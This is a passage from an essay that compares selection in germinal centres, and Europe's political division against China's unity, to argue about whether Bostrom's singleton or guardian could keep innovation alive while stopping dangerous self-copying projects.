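It happens in germinal centres, clusters of a few thousand cells that form in lymph nodes and similar tissues within days of an infection or vaccination. *Germinal Center B Cells Replace Their Antigen Receptors in Dark Zones* describes their two parts, a dark zone and a light zone. In the dark zone, B cells divide while an enzyme called AID damages their antibody genes, and faulty repairs leave mutations. The usual estimate is one mutation per 1,000 DNA letters per division, about a million times the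 ordinary rate. The stretches that determine what an antibody binds to total about 700 letters, so each daughter cell acquires about 0.7 mutations on average.

The B cells then move to the light zone, where other cells display the antigen, the foreign molecule the antibodies must recognise. B cells that bind it strongly take up more of it and show fragments to helper T cells. There are too few helper T cells for all the B cells, so B cells that bind weakly tend to get no help and die. Those that get help return to the dark zone, divide and mutate again.

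Most mutations that have an effect are harmful. In *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape*, DeWitt, Vora and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of nearly every possible change to a mouse antibody that binds a chicken protein, changing one amino acid at a time. Of 4,145 changes, 1,474 at least halved either the strength of binding or the amount of antibody that cells displayed. Only 149 at least doubled the binding strength.

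The researchers then gave mice B cells that all started with this antibody, immunised the mice and examined 119 germinal centres. Binding had improved in 117 of them. The average gain was about sevenfold after 15 days and tenfold after 20. In simulations with the same mutation biases but no selection, binding fell to about a third of its original strength by day 15 and a fifth by day 20. The researchers estimated most binding strengths by adding up the effects of individual mutations, and these estimates agreed fairly well with direct measurements. However, they tested only one antibody, which already bound well.

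Selection was reliable overall but inaccurate in any one case. On average, the cells whose descendants took over a germinal centre bound better than only about two-thirds of the other cells there. A lineage with a tenfold advantage in binding doubled about once a day relative to its competitors. Many such small biases added up to a large improvement in binding.

A B cell that kept mutating while it multiplied would soon spoil a good antibody. If each division had a one-third chance of changing the larger of the two antibody genes, only about 18 of the 1,024 cells produced by ten divisions would keep the original version. In *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting*, Pae, Schwan and colleagues (2025) examined 12 germinal centres, each taken over by one cell's descendants, and found the original version in an average of 32 per cent of the sampled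 cells. They estimated that mutation had slowed to about 0.3 per 1,000 letters per division. Rapidly dividing cells seem to skip the resting phase in which mutation occurs. In *Regulated somatic hypermutation enhances antibody affinity maturation*, Merkenschlager, Pyo and colleagues also found that B cells with better antibodies divided more often but mutated less per division.

The body limits this competition in several ways. Mutations occur mainly in the antibody genes, helper T cells, which do not mutate in this way, select which B cells continue, and a germinal centre usually closes after a few weeks or months. Children do not inherit the improved genes. Even so, AID sometimes damages other genes, and Rockefeller University's *New understanding of B cell mutation strategies could have implications for vaccines* attributes most human B-cell lymphomas to AID's mistakes.

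The search also covers only nearby possibilities. DeWitt and colleagues identified 64 valuable mutations that required more than one letter of DNA to change in the same place, but only 1.8 per cent of the 8,744 cells they sequenced had any of these. After ten weeks, some cells had a predicted binding strength more than 10,000 times the original, but the best had reached it mainly by combining mutations that were already common in the first weeks. Difficult targets need more rounds of mutation. According to *The Complex Interplay between DNA Injury and Repair in Enzymatically Induced Mutagenesis*, effective antibodies against influenza can have 30 to 40 mutations, while those against HIV can have more than 100.

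### Divided Europe and unified China

People can copy a good idea without anyone dying, so a society's adaptability depends largely on whether new ideas get tried. Many historians think political division gave Europe an advantage here, and Montesquieu made a version of this argument in 1748. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel estimates that the Roman Empire at its height ruled roughly 80 per cent of Europe's population, and that no later power ruled more than about 20 per cent for long. China's empire, by contrast, broke up several times but reunified within a few centuries each time. Scheidel argues that because nobody rebuilt Rome's empire, Europe's rulers, cities, churches and merchants had to keep bargaining and competing, which eventually made modern economic growth possible.

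In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr adds that scholars could escape a hostile ruler. Thomas Hobbes fled to Paris in 1640 because he feared Parliament, and fled back to London about eleven years later, after *Leviathan* had offended exiled royalists and the French clergy. Mokyr thinks political division worked only because scholars also shared their findings across borders, so people in other countries could still read ideas that one country suppressed.

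Suppose each ruler has a 90 per cent chance of suppressing an idea. Under one ruler, the idea has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Under twenty rulers who decide independently, the chance that at least one allows it is 88 per cent. If all twenty follow the same church half the time, and the church is also 90 per cent likely to suppress the idea, the chance falls to 49 per cent.

The same arithmetic also favours dangerous ideas. If twenty countries each have an independent 90 per cent chance of preventing the construction of some terrible weapon, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will fail. A guardian would have to close the escape route that Hobbes used, at least for weapons, and it would be hard to give it that power without also letting it block books.

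*Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), by the economists Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng, models rulers who tax their subjects to pay for defence. In the model, a severe threat from one direction favours a single large state that can concentrate its army there, while threats from several directions are hard for one capital to deal with, so several states survive. China's main threat came from the steppe to the north, whereas Europe faced smaller threats on several sides.

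The model predicts that a unified empire will tax people less, because it has no comparable neighbours to compete with, and that its population will grow faster in peacetime. But when an invader breaks through, the damage reaches more people, so the population falls more sharply. Ko, Koyama and Sng found that evidence on wars, capital cities, taxes and population in China and Europe was consistent with these predictions. They did not measure innovation. Their work supports the claim that a single authority is a single point of failure, but it also shows that people gain from peace and low taxes.

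Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues (2023), in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis*, tested the idea that Europe's mountains and coastlines kept it divided. They split the land into small cells, each of which starts as its own state. Neighbouring states fight and absorb one another, more slowly where the terrain is difficult. In simulations from 1000 BCE to 1500 CE, differences in topography alone were enough to produce a divided Europe and a unified China. They were not necessary, though. Differences in farmland productivity alone produced the same result, because northern China has a large and very productive core from which a state could expand.

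This study explains why Europe was divided, but it does not show whether division made Europe richer. If geography caused the division, Europe did not stay divided merely because it was already growing, which removes one objection to Scheidel's argument. But the same coasts and rivers could also have encouraged trade directly, so we cannot use geography to isolate the effect of division.

### Cases that do not fit

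Competition between Europe's states took many lives and a great deal of money. Most estimates put the German lands' population loss in the Thirty Years' War (1618 to 1648) at 15 to 35 per cent. Britain spent most of its public revenue between 1688 and 1815 on wars and on the debts they left. Some of the innovation that competition produced was in weapons, which helped Europeans conquer other peoples.

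Song China (960–1279) is a common counter-example to the link between division and invention, but it shows only that a large empire can be inventive, not that one without rivals can. Its printers developed movable type, its sailors navigated by compass, and its government issued paper money. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that it produced about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, although later historians have questioned the figure. But the Song never controlled all of China. They paid the neighbouring Liao empire for peace and lost the north to another rival, the Jin, in 1127.

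The stronger objection is that places can be divided without growing. Europe was divided for about a thousand years after the fall of Rome before it pulled ahead of China. India split into competing states as the Mughal Empire declined in the eighteenth century, but this did not produce an industrial revolution. Innovation in Europe also sped up between 1500 and 1900, while the number of states, by Charles Tilly's count, fell to about 25. Twenty-five rulers would still be plenty in the invented example, so the fall does not refute Mokyr, but it suggests that more division brings little benefit beyond a certain point. Scheidel regards division as necessary but not sufficient for the breakthrough, which is difficult to test because modern growth started only once.

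Freedom within states may matter as much as rivalry between them. The economists Michel Serafinelli and Guido Tabellini traced where notable Europeans were born and where they moved between the eleventh and nineteenth centuries, and found that cities tended to produce and attract more of them after gaining self-government. A self-governing city can exist under a king or emperor, so this kind of freedom could in principle exist under a guardian too.

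### Letting novelty happen and stepping in later

Bostrom rejects a ban on all experimentation because it would fossilize society. He writes that a singleton could instead permit novelty and intervene later if a development turned malignant. It would need to act only against agents that threatened to take over the resources of the lives it protected, since many others would be harmless or useful, as many other species are to people.

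Intervening later works only if the harm grows slowly. Suppose a guardian takes four weeks to notice a harmful program and decide what to do. By then there are 16 times as many copies if their number doubles every week, and about 270 million times as many if it doubles every day. A guardian might therefore have to confine experiments with anything that copies itself quickly, as the body confines most hypermutation to germinal centres, while leaving people free to try new schools, taxes or ways of farming. That would preserve much of ordinary innovation but restrict research on self-copying machines and organisms, which might yield some of the most valuable discoveries.

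China's recent history shows that experiments can work under a single authority. In late 1978, farmers in the village of Xiaogang secretly divided their collective's land among households. Provincial officials tolerated such arrangements, and the national government later adopted them. China's grain output rose from about 305 million tonnes in 1978 to 407 million in 1984, although higher state prices and more fertiliser also contributed. The same state had imposed collective farming on the whole country in the 1950s, before the great famine. Its leaders in 1978 could see that Japan, Taiwan and Hong Kong were much richer, whereas a guardian would have no neighbours to compare itself with.

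The Chinese experiments also never extended to the Communist Party's hold on power. Bostrom's singleton has a similar limit, since he wants it to intervene to protect its own constitution. An attempt to improve the guardian would then be hard to tell apart from an attack on it. Similarly, B cells compete to bind an antigen but not to change how a germinal centre works. Selection among animals shaped how germinal centres work over hundreds of millions of years, as those with worse immune systems left fewer offspring.

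Competition within a guardian's rules could probably replace competition between wholes where people can agree on what counts as success and measure it, as with crop yields or new medicines. It is much less likely to improve the rules themselves, which Hanson expects to rot under a world government. A guardian could reduce this problem by fixing only a few rules and letting provinces govern themselves differently, but each additional freedom would make it harder to stop a dangerous project early.

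Experiments with microbes could test part of this judgement. Researchers could evolve some populations of bacteria under a single fixed standard of success, and let other populations with different standards compete and replace one another. They could then move all the populations to conditions that nobody had selected for, keeping the total number of cells the same in each treatment. If the populations under one standard adapted just as quickly, competition within fixed rules would look like a better substitute.

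Historians could look for states that lost their last serious rival and check whether local experiments still changed central policy afterwards. The most informative cases would be those in which the central government dropped one of its own rules because of a local trial, as China dropped collective farming within about five years of the events in Xiaogang.
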